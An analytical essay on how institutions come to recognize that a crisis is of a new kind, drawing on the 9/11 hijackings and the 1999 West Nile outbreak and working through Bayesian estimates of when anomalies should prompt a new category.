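# How long institutions take to see that a crisis is of a new kind

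## What it means to recognize a crisis as a new kind

Fire departments, health agencies, regulators and companies sort crises into types and have a plan for each, so that people can act quickly even when they have little time and few facts. Occasionally an event looks like one of these types but has a different cause. The people in charge then follow the wrong plan until they reclassify the event and change their response, which can take minutes or years. In the hijackings of 11 September 2001, this delay began and ended within one morning.

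### The hijackings of 11 September 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen men took over four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, outside Washington. The fourth, United Airlines Flight 93, crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Officials and flight crews had a procedure suited to the hijackings they knew. The 9/11 Commission (2004) traced the crews' part of it to scores of cases going back to the 1960s. Crews learned to accommodate hijackers' demands, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the record showed that the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. On this view, hijackers wanted something they could be given, usually asylum or the release of prisoners.

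*We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, lists three assumptions behind the military's part in responding to a hijacking. The first was that the plane would be easy to find, because the pilot would report the hijacking by radio or set the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on controllers' screens, to code 7500. The second was that there would be time for a request for fighters to go from the controller to FAA headquarters, then to the Pentagon's command center and the office of the secretary of defense, and for an order to go back down to the air defenders. The third was that the hijackers would not intend to crash the plane. The fighters' job was to follow from five miles behind and report what they saw.

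All three assumptions failed. The hijackers switched off the transponders on three of the four planes. The military had nine minutes' warning of American Airlines Flight 11 before it hit the North Tower at 8:46:40, and less or none for the other planes.

On September 11, 2001, controllers at first mistook the hijackings for equipment failures. When Flight 11 stopped answering at 8:14, its controller thought the plane had a radio problem. He changed his mind about ten minutes later, when he heard a stranger on the frequency telling the passengers to stay quiet. The controller following American 77 had heard nothing about New York when the plane vanished from his screen at 8:56. He concluded that it had suffered a serious electrical or mechanical failure, and at 9:08 his center asked Air Force search and rescue to look for a downed aircraft. By then Flight 77 was flying back toward Washington,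 and it struck the Pentagon at 9:37.

United 93 left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late. At 9:24 the cockpit received a United dispatcher's warning to beware of intrusions, which said that two aircraft had hit the World Trade Center. The captain, Jason Dahl, asked the dispatcher to confirm it. The hijackers attacked at 9:28, and at 9:32 one of them announced that there was a bomb on board and told everyone to sit, much as a hijacker of the old kind might have done. Shortly afterwards passengers and crew began making phone calls. At least ten passengers and two crew members reached people on the ground, and at least five of the calls touched on the attacks in New York. One caller said the passengers took a vote. At 9:57, at most 25 minutes after the first calls, they rushed the cockpit, and the voice recorder picked up one of them shouting that they would die if they did not get in.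 At 10:03:11 the hijackers, seconds from losing control of the plane, crashed it about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

Word that United 93 had been hijacked reached FAA headquarters by 9:34. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and were told that people well above them had to decide. At 9:49 the FAA's command center raised the question again, and someone at headquarters replied, "Oh, God, I don't know." No one at headquarters ever requested fighters. The air defenders first heard of United 93 at 10:07, after it had crashed. They received authority to shoot down a hijacked airliner at 10:31, but their commanders did not pass it to the pilots over Washington because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it.

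The comparison slightly favors the passengers. They had one plane to think about, and their relatives could tell them what had already happened to two others. Officials were dealing with thousands of aircraft and a stream of false reports, and some of them usefully broke procedure, as when controllers in Boston telephoned the air defenders directly instead of waiting for headquarters. Still, at 9:00, three minutes before United 175 hit the South Tower, a passenger named Peter Hanson had already told his father by phone that he thought the hijackers meant to fly into a building. Passengers could act on a new interpretation immediately, while a controller needed someone senior to agree.

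### Categories, anomalies and frames

A *category*, or class, is a set of events that share a cause and therefore call for the same response. A hijacking for ransom and a suicide hijacking may look identical for the first half hour, but they belong to different categories because the hijackers want different things and because cooperation, the right policy in a ransom hijacking, is fatal in a suicide hijacking. The *first filing* is the category an institution first assigns to an event, whether or not anyone announces it. When the Indianapolis center, which was handling American 77, asked for a search for wreckage, it had filed the flight as a crash.

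An *anomaly* is an observation that should be rare or impossible if the current category is right, so the same fact can be an anomaly under one category and ordinary under another. The FAA regarded the simultaneous loss of radio and transponder as rare and alarming, but also as a normal sign of catastrophic failure or a crash. Anyone who believed that American 77 had crashed would have expected the silence. For them, the anomaly was the plane's radar trace, which reappeared on the Indianapolis screens at 9:05, moving east. The staff there did not see it because they were looking west and southwest, along the route the plane should have taken.

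*Missed novelty* is treating a new kind of event as a familiar one, as the Indianapolis controller reasonably did. *False novelty* is the opposite error. For example, at about 10:30 that morning, people in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Vice President Dick Cheney again authorized fighters to engage what turned out to be a medical evacuation helicopter.

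When a group files a crisis under a particular kind, it usually does so because of its *frame*, the set of concepts it uses to decide which facts matter and how they connect. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that defends the continent's airspace, was created to counter Soviet bombers. On September 11, 2001, its fighters from Langley, Virginia, took off at 9:30, and the pilots had not been told why. When the lead pilot saw the Pentagon burning, he thought of a Russian cruise missile fired from the sea. He had no evidence of one, but it was a kind of attack that his frame included. A frame may also concern the organization itself. *A "worldview" of disaster*, a study of the 1994 South Canyon fire in Colorado, contrasts organizations that attend mainly to their own units with organizations that look at themselves from the position of the product or customer. The 9:49 exchange about United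 93 shows the first orientation, since people were asking who should decide while the plane flew on.

### Routine emergencies and crises

In *Managing Crises* (2009), Arnold Howitt and Herman "Dutch" Leonard, who founded a program on crisis leadership at Harvard, draw a related distinction between routine emergencies and crises. The difference is novelty, and size matters only when it exceeds what responders have prepared for. A hurricane or a large fire can be a routine emergency. It is urgent and dangerous, but people have dealt with similar events before and have plans, equipment and experienced commanders. They need to recognize the type of event and carry out the plan with adjustments. In a crisis, some significant part of the situation is new, nobody is expert in all of it, and the prepared actions may be useless or harmful. *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises* (Howitt, Leonard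 and Giles, 2017) describes a spectrum between the two, with increasing degrees of novelty.

A crisis also requires a different way of working. In routine emergencies, a clear hierarchy under a commander chosen for past performance works well. LoBianco's account of the Harvard program summarizes the pair's advice for a crisis: leaders have to improvise, consult people from agencies they seldom deal with, and accept that they'll make mistakes. Someone who mistakes a crisis for a routine emergency therefore picks both the wrong plan and the wrong way of making decisions.

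In this scheme, a crisis can be novel in three ways. It may be unprecedented. It may be of a familiar sort but far larger than anyone has prepared for, like the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, which LoBianco gives as an example. Or several emergencies may strike together, as when an earthquake and tsunami in Japan in 2011 led to the nuclear disaster at Fukushima. Novelty in this sense is broader than a new category as defined above, since an enormous wildfire has a familiar cause. In all three cases, the stored response no longer works.

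Howitt (2012), in *Catastrophic Disasters*, a lecture drawing on the joint work, adds that an event counts as new if it is new to the organizations that have to deal with it, whether or not it has happened elsewhere. The hijackings were new in this sense because nobody at the FAA or the airlines had handled several at once, though such a plot had succeeded abroad more than 30 years earlier. Terrorists flying the airliners themselves had no precedent anywhere, as far as the Commission's staff knew when they wrote *Staff Statement 3*.

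The hijackings were a new kind of crisis even though officials had imagined something like them. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*, aviation authorities had considered suicide hijackings as early as 1998 but thought them unlikely and concentrated on explosives. NORAD had run exercises against aircraft used as weapons, but its planners assumed that such a plane would come from abroad, which would leave time to identify it. Controllers and pilots still followed procedures that did not account for such an attack.

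### Crises that arrive slowly

When the second plane hit the second tower, it was clear within seconds that the crisis was of a new kind. Howitt calls such crises sudden and distinguishes them from emergent ones, which begin as ordinary trouble and get worse, as in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Emergent crises look routine at first partly because, for a while, they cannot be told from an operation's normal variation, and no line marks the point where that variation becomes something else. By the time it does, an organization has usually sent in people chosen for their skill with the routine version. They may discount information that doesn't fit, and their leaders may see reversing course as a risk to their careers. Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes (2020) similarly argue in *Novel Risks* that companies' routine management of known risks often gets in the way of recognizing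 new ones.

There is a case for treating an event as routine. Howitt puts routine emergencies at 98 percent or more of what response organizations do, though he gives no count behind the figure. If it is even roughly right, an official who assumes an event is familiar is nearly always correct, and people will soon stop listening to one who keeps announcing new kinds of crisis.

The organizational theorist Karl Weick explained how a first interpretation of a crisis becomes hard to change. He used *sensemaking* to mean the way people turn a confusing stream of events into a situation they can name and act on. *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (Weick, 1988) argued that people do much of this by acting and then looking at what happened. Their preconceptions guide what they notice and do, and their actions change the situation, often to fit the preconceptions. They can recognize only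 the categories they have learned from experience. Once they have taken a public and irrevocable position, they build a justification for it, which becomes an assumption that nobody examines. Weick's main case was the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, where managers had committed themselves to secrecy, partly to avoid alarming people. During the leak, staff turned the siren off after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for 90 minutes. Weick relied on other people's accounts of Bhopal, so his analysis interprets the disaster but does not test the theory. The theory implies that the assumptions an institution has defended in public will be the last it gives up, a prediction that can be checked in other crises.

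Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a *creeping crisis* as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, is foreshadowed by earlier events, receives varying amounts of attention and gets an inadequate response from the authorities. Such a threat can go without formal recognition for months or years. Officials may deal competently with one symptom, so that people stop worrying while the underlying problem grows. The paper's examples include AIDS, which American politicians did not speak of for years. The Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the actor Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Paying too little attention to a crisis is a different failure from putting it in the wrong category. Dutch experts had warned about organized crime for years before gunmen killed the lawyer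 Derk Wiersum in 2019. Politicians knew what organized crime was but did not treat it as urgent. An event can also get plenty of attention and still be put in the wrong category.

### Three dates

Macroeconomists use the term "recognition lag" for the time between the start of a downturn and the moment policymakers notice it. They keep it separate from the time needed to agree on a policy and the time the policy needs to work. The same idea applies to crises of a new kind, except that the lag ends when an institution sees what kind of trouble it has, even if it noticed the trouble itself at once.

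The delay can be measured with three dates: the date of the earliest available evidence that the crisis does not fit its original category, the date the institution officially changes the category, and the date its actions change to match. *Recognition lag* is the time between the first and second dates, and *response lag* is the time between the second and third.

On 11 September, the American air defense system's first evidence that this was not an ordinary hijacking came at 8:46:40, when a plane that controllers knew had been hijacked hit a building. The official view changed at about 9:39, when the officer running the Pentagon's emergency conference call opened it by saying that an air attack on North America might be in progress. The response changed at 10:31 at the earliest, with the authority to shoot. The recognition lag was therefore about 52 minutes, and the response lag was about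 the same.

Each of these times involves a judgment. At 8:46:40 nobody had all the evidence, and at 8:48 a manager at the FAA's New York center was still describing Flight 11 as a plane in the air. The clock could fairly start at 9:03:11, when the second plane struck, which would shrink the recognition lag to 36 minutes. Counting from when the evidence existed makes institutions look slower than they felt to the people inside them, but the lag should include the time they take to put the evidence together. Private conviction does not count as an official change. The officer who spoke at 9:39 had thought "terrorist attack" as soon as he heard of the second crash, but for half an hour that changed little. The lag also depends on which institution is measured. The FAA ordered every aircraft in the country to land soon after 9:42, almost 50 minutes before the air defenders had permission to shoot.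 The first date is even harder to fix for a creeping crisis, because the early evidence is scattered over years and most of it looked like noise.

### The category and the forecast

The label also determines what people expect to happen next. People normally forecast an event's outcome from the outcomes of similar past events, which forecasters call the *reference class*. Whoever names the category therefore chooses the reference class, often without realizing it.

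The FAA's rule that long hijackings tend to end peacefully was a forecast of this kind. It was sound for the cases it came from, in which each quiet minute made a peaceful end more likely, so waiting made sense. But if the hijackers intend to crash the plane, each minute of waiting brings it closer to its target. The crews' training and the military's protocol both drew on the earlier hijackings, and more data from such cases would only have made officials more confident.

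Deciding how many odd observations justify abandoning the old category is a question of probability. Predicting what will happen next is harder, because the forecaster may have only one or two cases of the new kind, and some of what they share will be coincidence. After the second crash on September 11, managers in Boston noticed that both planes were Boeing 767s bound across the continent from Boston's Logan airport. They guessed that Delta 1989, a 767 flying from Logan to Las Vegas, would be next, and the air defenders ordered fighters from Ohio and Michigan to intercept it. Delta 1989 had not been hijacked. Its transponder stayed on throughout, and it landed safely in Cleveland. The other two hijacked planes had taken off from Dulles and Newark.

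## When the evidence should tip toward a new category

Familiar crises produce odd facts too, so an official can't conclude from a single odd fact that the category is wrong. The official can use probability theory to work out how many odd facts should change their mind, and what else that number depends on.

### Counting anomalies

Bayes's theorem is the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The philosopher Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, illustrates it with a factory where a new machine makes 5,000 can openers a day and an old one makes 1,000. One percent of the new machine's can openers are defective, as are 3 percent of the old machine's. Someone picks a can opener at random and finds a defect. The old machine makes only a sixth of the output, but it makes 30 of the day's 80 defective can openers, so the chance that this one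 came from it is 3/8. A defect is three times as probable if the old machine made the can opener as if the new one did. This factor of three is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable an observation is under one explanation as under another.

The calculation works because the factory has only two machines. An official can't be sure the list of known crises is complete, so the list needs a *residual category*, a "none of the known types" option with its own probability. The category's probability before anyone looks at the evidence is its *prior*.

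Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that 1% of the emergencies an agency meets are of a new kind. Suppose also that a given anomaly appears in 60% of the new ones and 10% of the familiar ones, a likelihood ratio of six, and that the agency can observe several such anomalies independently. Out of 100,000 emergencies:

| Anomalies seen | New emergencies that show them | Familiar emergencies that show them | Probability that the emergency is new |
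|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| One | 600 | 9,900 | 6% |
| Two | 360 | 990 | 27% |
| Three | 216 | 99 | 69% |

After one anomaly, the official should still think the familiar category is much more likely. The controller who blamed Flight 11's silence on its radio was reasoning well at that point. Each anomaly multiplies the odds of a new category by six, but the probability barely moves at first and then jumps, which is one reason recognition can look sudden from outside.

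### Changing one input at a time

Suppose two teams investigate the same emergency separately. One has seen two of the anomalies and puts the probability that the crisis is of a new kind at 27%. The other has seen one and puts it at 6%. Both sensibly keep the familiar label, though together they have enough evidence to drop it. They need to share their observations, because if they compared only their probabilities, the average would be about 17%. Investigators worked separately like this in New York in 1999, early in the West Nile outbreak.

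People can also make an anomaly count for less by partly explaining it away. If they decide that a faulty instrument or an unusual patient would produce it in 40% of familiar cases instead of 10%, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, and it takes twelve anomalies to pass 50%. That explanation is justified only if faulty instruments or unusual patients are that common, which someone can often check.

If the official's list has no residual category, the prior for a new kind of crisis is zero, and no ratio can raise it. Three hundred anomalies will only move probability around among the familiar categories, and the one that fits least badly may end up looking nearly certain. Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange (2008) make the same point about physics in *Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison*, calling the probability of an unknown, better model "doubt". They suggest that a starting doubt anywhere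 from one in 100,000 to one in ten might be plausible. With a ratio of six, it takes seven anomalies to pass 50% from the bottom of that range and two from the top. An error in the prior by a factor of 10,000 therefore changes the answer by five anomalies, which is still five months if they arrive once a month.

This assumes that the anomalies are independent, and often they aren't. An electrical fault that silences an airliner's radio may also silence its transponder, so the second silence adds little evidence against an electrical fault. Similarly, three agencies repeating one laboratory's result supply only one observation. Three anomalies that always occur together count as one, and the probability is 6%, not 69%. If the second and third are each only twice as likely under "something new" once the first has happened, the combined ratio is 24 and the probability is about 20%. The official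 therefore has to ask how surprising each new anomaly is, given the ones already known.

Facts that fit a familiar emergency are evidence too. If the official has also seen two things that are twice as likely in a familiar emergency, three anomalies bring the probability of a new kind of crisis to only 35%. Someone who counts only the anomalies will tend to mistake familiar emergencies for new ones.

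### Where a prior for novelty can come from

The 1 percent prior above was invented. Howitt's rough figure for routine emergencies would put it at 2 percent or less. Two formulas instead estimate the prior from a count of past cases.

The Chinese restaurant process is one way to set the starting probability that a case is of a new type. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) describes customers who enter a restaurant with endless tables one at a time. Each either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. Tables stand for types and customers for cases. After *n* cases, the probability that the next is of a new type is *a*/(*n* + *a*), where *a* is a positive number that sets how readily new types appear. With *a* = 1, an agency that has handled 99 cases of familiar types should give a new type a probability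 of 1%. After 999 cases, it should give 0.1%. Three anomalies, each six times as likely under a new type as under a familiar one, then raise the probability to only 18%, so the agency needs four to pass 50%. The agency should therefore become slower to recognize a new type as it gains experience, provided the world stays the same.

The number of types an agency has already found limits its choice of *a*. According to *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (2012), the number of types grows roughly as *a* times the natural logarithm of *n*. With *a* = 1, a thousand cases should fall into about seven types. An agency that has found 20 types in its first thousand cases should use an *a* of about three, which triples the prior for a new type to 0.3%.

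Psychologists apply a related idea to animal learning in *latent-cause* models, in which an animal sorts its experiences by their hidden causes. In the model in *The computational nature of memory modification*, the animal infers a new cause when the existing ones predict badly. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested a consequence of this in rats. The rats first heard three tones that each ended with a shock to the feet. The next day they heard the tone 24 times. One group received no shocks, a second received five at widening intervals, and a third received five at narrowing intervals. No rats were shocked on the last nine tones, and by then all three groups froze about equally. The researchers later gave some of the rats two shocks without the tone, as a reminder, and played the tone again the following day. Rats from the no-shock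 and narrowing-interval groups froze for 54% and 56% of the tone, and rats from the widening-interval group froze for only 32%.

Gershman and colleagues propose that when the shocks stopped abruptly, the rats inferred a new situation and kept the old memory intact, whereas when the shocks faded out, they attributed the change to the old cause and revised what they expected of it. The groups were small, with eight to twelve rats each, and inferring a rat's beliefs from its freezing depends on a theory. If people do something similar, though, it would help explain why creeping crises are hard to recognize. When anomalies arrive in small steps, people can widen the old category a little each time, until a case that would have been surprising a year ago counts as normal. In the calculation, this has the same effect as the excuses that cut the ratio to 1.5.

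The other formula needs no number like *a*. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next case will be of an unseen type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of cases. If an agency has logged 200 incidents and eight types appear once, the estimate is 8/200, or 4%. With that prior, two anomalies that each have a ratio of six raise the probability to 60%, so the agency needs one fewer anomaly than before. Software testers use the same estimate, and *STADS* (2018) inverts it to get a waiting time. At 4%, a tester should expect a new type about once every 25 cases.

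The estimate works because any one of the 200 incidents could have come last. The last incident would have been new on arrival only if no other incident shared its type, which is true of eight of them. This gives the chance of novelty after 199 incidents, not 200, so the estimate runs slightly high. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, and after 50 reports they averaged 8.1% and 7.7%. They call the estimate an upper bound, but that holds only on average, since in the 25-report simulations it fell below the true figure almost half the time.

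Both formulas depend on how finely people divide the types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from wearable sensors by activity and got 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. At each step, more of the data fell into types with too few examples to learn from. From the same incidents, an agency with broad categories will therefore calculate a lower chance of novelty than one with narrow categories. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to draw the lines, which is close to defining a category by its response. A failure can count as unseen if the fixes already in place would not deal with it.

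Li and colleagues also measured how much data a confident answer takes. They had identified 538 categories of failure in about 5,000 records of AI coding agents at work. They repeatedly drew sessions from this set until they could be 95% sure that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which took about 3,000 sessions on average. Few agencies have records of 3,000 comparable crises, and an AI incident database would help only if people sorted its entries by cause.

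Both formulas fail when the world is changing. They ignore the order of past cases, so a case from 1970 lowers the prior as much as one from last month. If a new technology or a new kind of attacker appears, the true chance of novelty rises while the formula's estimate keeps falling with every routine case. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds because, with a fixed mix of cases, the chance of meeting an unseen type can only decrease as testers find more types. If that chance could change arbitrarily from one case to the next, they write, the problem would be "hopeless", since past cases would give no information about future ones. They can correct for a change in the mix only if they know what the change is.

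Cases that come in runs cause a different error. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that when each case tends to repeat the one before, the Good–Turing estimate can stay too low however much data comes in. An agency that logs 60 cases from one outbreak has few types that appear only once, so it may conclude that it has seen nearly everything. It would do better to count the outbreak as a single case. To allow for change, it can count only recent years or keep the prior at or above some minimum, such as 1%. The agency has to choose that minimum by judgment, because past records can't determine it.

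### Believing and acting

An official can act as if a crisis is new before believing that it is. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, which means treating a familiar crisis as new. Let *M* be the extra loss from a miss, which means treating a new crisis as familiar. If *p* is the probability that the crisis is new, the average loss is (1 − *p*) × *F* from acting and *p* × *M* from waiting. Acting therefore has the smaller average loss when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

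Doctors use this rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, on treatment in rural Burkina Faso, traces it to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* derives it by comparing the expected value of treating with that of not treating.

Suppose a food-safety agency is investigating a cluster of poisonings that resembles a familiar bacterial outbreak. A needless recall would cost $2 million, and missing a new contaminant would cost $38 million more than catching it now. The threshold for a recall is therefore 2/(2 + 38), or 5%. With the earlier numbers, a single anomaly brings the probability of a new contaminant to 5.7%. Waiting then has an expected cost of about $2.2 million, compared with about $1.9 million for a recall, so the agency should order the recall after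 one anomaly, even though it still believes the outbreak is almost certainly the familiar one. The response changes before the category does, so the response lag is negative.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the action being considered, so one crisis can have several thresholds. Calling in a second laboratory costs little and makes sense even when a new kind of crisis is very unlikely. On September 11, grounding every aircraft caused delays, while shooting down an airliner by mistake would have killed everyone on board, so it was reasonable to require more certainty before shooting one down. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should also include people's reduced attention to the next warning, which is hard to put in dollars and easy to leave out.

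*Unintended Consequences* (2026) formally describes a decision-maker who suspects that her set of models is incomplete. She values an action partly by what her models predict and partly by a value she assigns to outcomes she hasn't thought of. The weight she gives those unknown outcomes can differ between actions. She can't add the missing models because she doesn't know what they are. This difficulty is the main objection to giving "something new" a probability at all.

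### The catch-all objection

Philosophers call the residual category the *catch-all hypothesis*, a term from Abner Shimony. It is the claim that every theory proposed so far is false. Salmon argued that nobody can say how probable the evidence is if that claim is true, because the catch-all covers every theory nobody has thought of yet, including some that would make the evidence certain. Working out that probability would mean guessing the future history of science. The 60% in the example above, the share of new emergencies that show the anomaly, is such a guess.

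The prior can also be disputed. In an exchange in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, Dennis Lindley was content to reserve some small probability for hypotheses he had not considered. George Barnard replied that the reserved amount could be anything up to one, and that the probability of every named hypothesis would then depend on it. The dispute continues in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which averages over rival theories to estimate whether AI systems are conscious. The paper considers adding an "Unknown Theory X" but raises the objection that the theory's probability and predictions would both be unknown. It advises caution about its totals partly because its list of theories is incomplete.

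Salmon avoided the problem by comparing only theories that someone has proposed. The ratio of two theories' probabilities depends only on their priors and on how well each predicts the evidence, because the catch-all cancels out. This suits an institution once somebody has named a specific alternative, such as hijackers who mean to crash the plane. Until then it offers little protection, because one of the familiar categories will always rank highest, even when they all fit the evidence badly.

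Starkman and colleagues address that gap by asking how well a good model, whatever it is, would typically fit data of this kind. They grow more doubtful of the known models when those fit much worse. Their standard is deliberately lenient, since even a correct model fits worse than average about half the time. They point out that physicists knew something was wrong with their account of Mercury's orbit before general relativity explained it. The method requires some idea of how complex the missing theory would be, but not a description of it. In the paper, they try it only on a simple artificial problem.

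In a crisis, the objection does limited damage to the calculation, because records show how often familiar emergencies produce the anomaly. If 10% of them do, the ratio can't exceed ten, since nothing is more than 100% likely. Starting from a 1% prior, one anomaly therefore can't raise the probability of a new kind of crisis above 50%, whatever that kind is, and two can only just do so. If the guess that the new kind has a 60% chance of producing the anomaly is wrong, the number needed is still three at 90% and rises to five at 30%. An official can therefore defend a range of three to five anomalies without being able to defend the 60% guess.

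de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the premise that people know nothing about a catch-all. Her example is someone who gets a wrapped book from a friend devoted to experimental literature. They may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, without being able to say what it is. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has grounds to expect that current ones will fail too. An agency can do the same by checking how often its first filings have turned out to be wrong, and whether anything set those cases apart early on.

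A more radical reply drops the catch-all. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends a prior that leaves out no reasonable hypothesis. It covers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. No computer can calculate this prior in full, so an emergency room couldn't use it, but it suggests how to treat a theory invented after seeing the data. If the theory merely lists the observations it was built to explain, its description is long and its prior tiny. An official who makes up a category to fit three particular anomalies should give it a starting probability well below 1%, and then see whether it predicts the fourth.

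## West Nile virus in New York, 1999

In the late summer of 1999, a virus that nobody had found in the Americas before killed seven people in and around New York City and made dozens more very sick. For more than three weeks, the official diagnosis was a different virus. Mosquitoes pass both viruses from birds to people, and both can cause encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed the participants the following year and published a day-by-day chronology in *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000). Some of the dates rest on people's memories, but the chronology shows who held each piece of evidence, and when.

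Scientists identified West Nile virus in Uganda in 1937, and before 1999 they had found it in Africa, the Middle East, Asia and Europe. Its American relative, the St. Louis encephalitis virus, occurs in most of the lower 48 states and causes about 30 confirmed human cases in a year without an outbreak. When officials mistakenly diagnosed St. Louis encephalitis in New York City in 1999, nobody had ever documented a person catching that disease there either.

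### Sick birds, then sick people

From about mid-June, a veterinarian in Queens treated crows that seemed to have nervous disorders. Reports of dead birds increased through July, and in August the wildlife pathologist at New York State's environmental department examined about 400. He checked for fungal infection, poison and bacteria, and told the Bronx Zoo that he was finding several causes but "no common thread."

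On August 20, Deborah Asnis, an infectious disease specialist at Flushing Hospital in Queens, noticed that doctors there had ordered far more spinal fluid tests than usual. Several elderly patients had what looked like encephalitis and an unusual muscle weakness. She called the city health department on August 23. According to the National Academies' *Secret Agents* (2002), the city had received nine reports of encephalitis in all of 1998 and now had four or five from one neighborhood within a week. Marcelle Layton, who ran the city's Bureau of Communicable Disease, spent an evening searching medical books for a form of encephalitis that caused such weakness and found none.

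By August 29, Layton's staff knew of eight suspected cases. Two days later, investigators found mosquito larvae in patients' backyards. On September 3, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that patients had tested positive for St. Louis encephalitis. The city began spraying against mosquitoes the same day.

### Why the first tests named the wrong virus

The CDC's laboratory in Fort Collins, Colorado, tested patients for antibodies against the virus rather than for the virus itself. In this kind of test, a technician exposes a patient's blood or spinal fluid to proteins from a known virus and measures how strongly the antibodies react. The result is positive if the reaction is at least three times as strong as a negative sample's.

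Antibodies to one virus often react to its relatives as well. West Nile and St. Louis encephalitis are especially closely related flaviviruses, and members of that family share parts of their outer protein. *West Nile Virus in the United States* (Roehrig, 2013) gives results for four New York patients who turned out to have West Nile. They scored between 4.7 and 5.5 against St. Louis encephalitis, which is clearly positive, but between 16 and 17.2 against West Nile. Anyone who had seen both sets of scores together would have suspected West Nile immediately.

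In early September the Fort Collins laboratory had not yet tested the patients for West Nile virus. It had about 30 virus proteins it could have used, and to save work it grouped them into panels by region. The panel for these patients covered what the CDC's *Outbreak of West Nile-Like Viral Encephalitis* (1999) calls "the common North American arboviruses," meaning viruses that insects and ticks spread. The panel included St. Louis encephalitis but not West Nile. Follow-up tests also covered eastern equine encephalitis, La Crosse, dengue, yellow fever and Powassan viruses, and St. Louis encephalitis fitted best. The laboratory was one of only two or three in the country that had the materials to test for West Nile. According to GAO, it didn't use them initially because its first result was consistent with St. Louis encephalitis.

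A test panel can identify only the viruses it includes. If a patient has a virus that isn't on the panel, the test comes up positive for its closest listed relative, and the result looks just like a correct diagnosis. A positive result for St. Louis encephalitis was about as probable in a patient with West Nile as in one with St. Louis encephalitis, so the likelihood ratio between the two was near one. The test was strong evidence that the patients had a flavivirus, but almost no evidence about which one.

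Roehrig, a CDC scientist who consulted outside experts during the outbreak, argues that the panels are meant to detect an out-of-place flavivirus through its resemblance to a local one, and that the laboratory then needs the virus, or pieces of it, to identify it. He adds that the city could not wait for that identification before fighting mosquitoes. Both points are fair, but the CDC could have announced "St. Louis encephalitis or a close relative" on September 3 without delaying the response.

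It is unclear how much later testing supported the diagnosis. Roehrig writes that the results of a more specific test, which checks whether a patient's blood can stop a live virus from infecting cells, were also consistent with St. Louis encephalitis. According to GAO's chronology, the laboratory started such tests on September 8 and found the results inconclusive on September 17. GAO's version is more likely to be accurate because it was written one year after the events, while Roehrig's was written fourteen years after.

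Gaps in panels built from past cases can also go unnoticed. Infectious Disease Alert's *A Cautionary Tale*, a newsletter article from that autumn, pointed out that West Nile might have gone unseen in the Americas because nobody had looked for it, and that some earlier cases of "St. Louis encephalitis" might have been West Nile. Stored bird tissue from the Bronx Zoo later tested negative, which suggests that the virus did arrive in 1999. The concern about misidentified cases is still sound. In hospital records from 2005 to 2010, *Use of Testing for West Nile Virus and Other Arboviruses* found 11 patients with a positive result for St. Louis encephalitis on a general panel, seven of whom also had results that fitted West Nile.

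### The dead birds

Over Labor Day weekend, September 4 to 6, people in both investigations began to suspect that the human outbreak and the bird deaths were connected. Animal health officials heard about the human outbreak on the news. An epidemiologist at the city health department heard about dead birds from callers to the city's new hotline and told the state and the CDC.

St. Louis encephalitis was not known to kill birds, so either the birds were dying of something else or the people did not have St. Louis encephalitis. CDC officials concluded that the birds were dying of something else. On September 10, city epidemiologists asked the CDC's bird specialist whether the two outbreaks were linked. He replied that many things can kill birds and that the timing was probably a coincidence.

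Around September 7, the state's public health veterinarian had e-mailed colleagues in places that had seen St. Louis encephalitis to ask whether birds had died there too. They all said no, which was good evidence that the disease was not killing New York's crows. But everyone in the exchange accepted the diagnosis of St. Louis encephalitis in people, so nobody treated the answers as a reason to doubt it. The veterinarian also looked up Rocio, a South American virus, and judged it an unlikely cause. This is the first time in the chronology that anyone considered a foreign virus.

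The diagnosis also affected which birds investigators wanted to test. On September 13, the CDC's specialist visited the Bronx Zoo and asked for blood from live birds. The head veterinarian refused because birds there were dying and he did not want to stress the others. He offered samples from the dead birds instead, but the specialist declined because his job was to test live birds for the human investigation. Testing live birds made sense if the virus was St. Louis encephalitis, which birds carry without dying.

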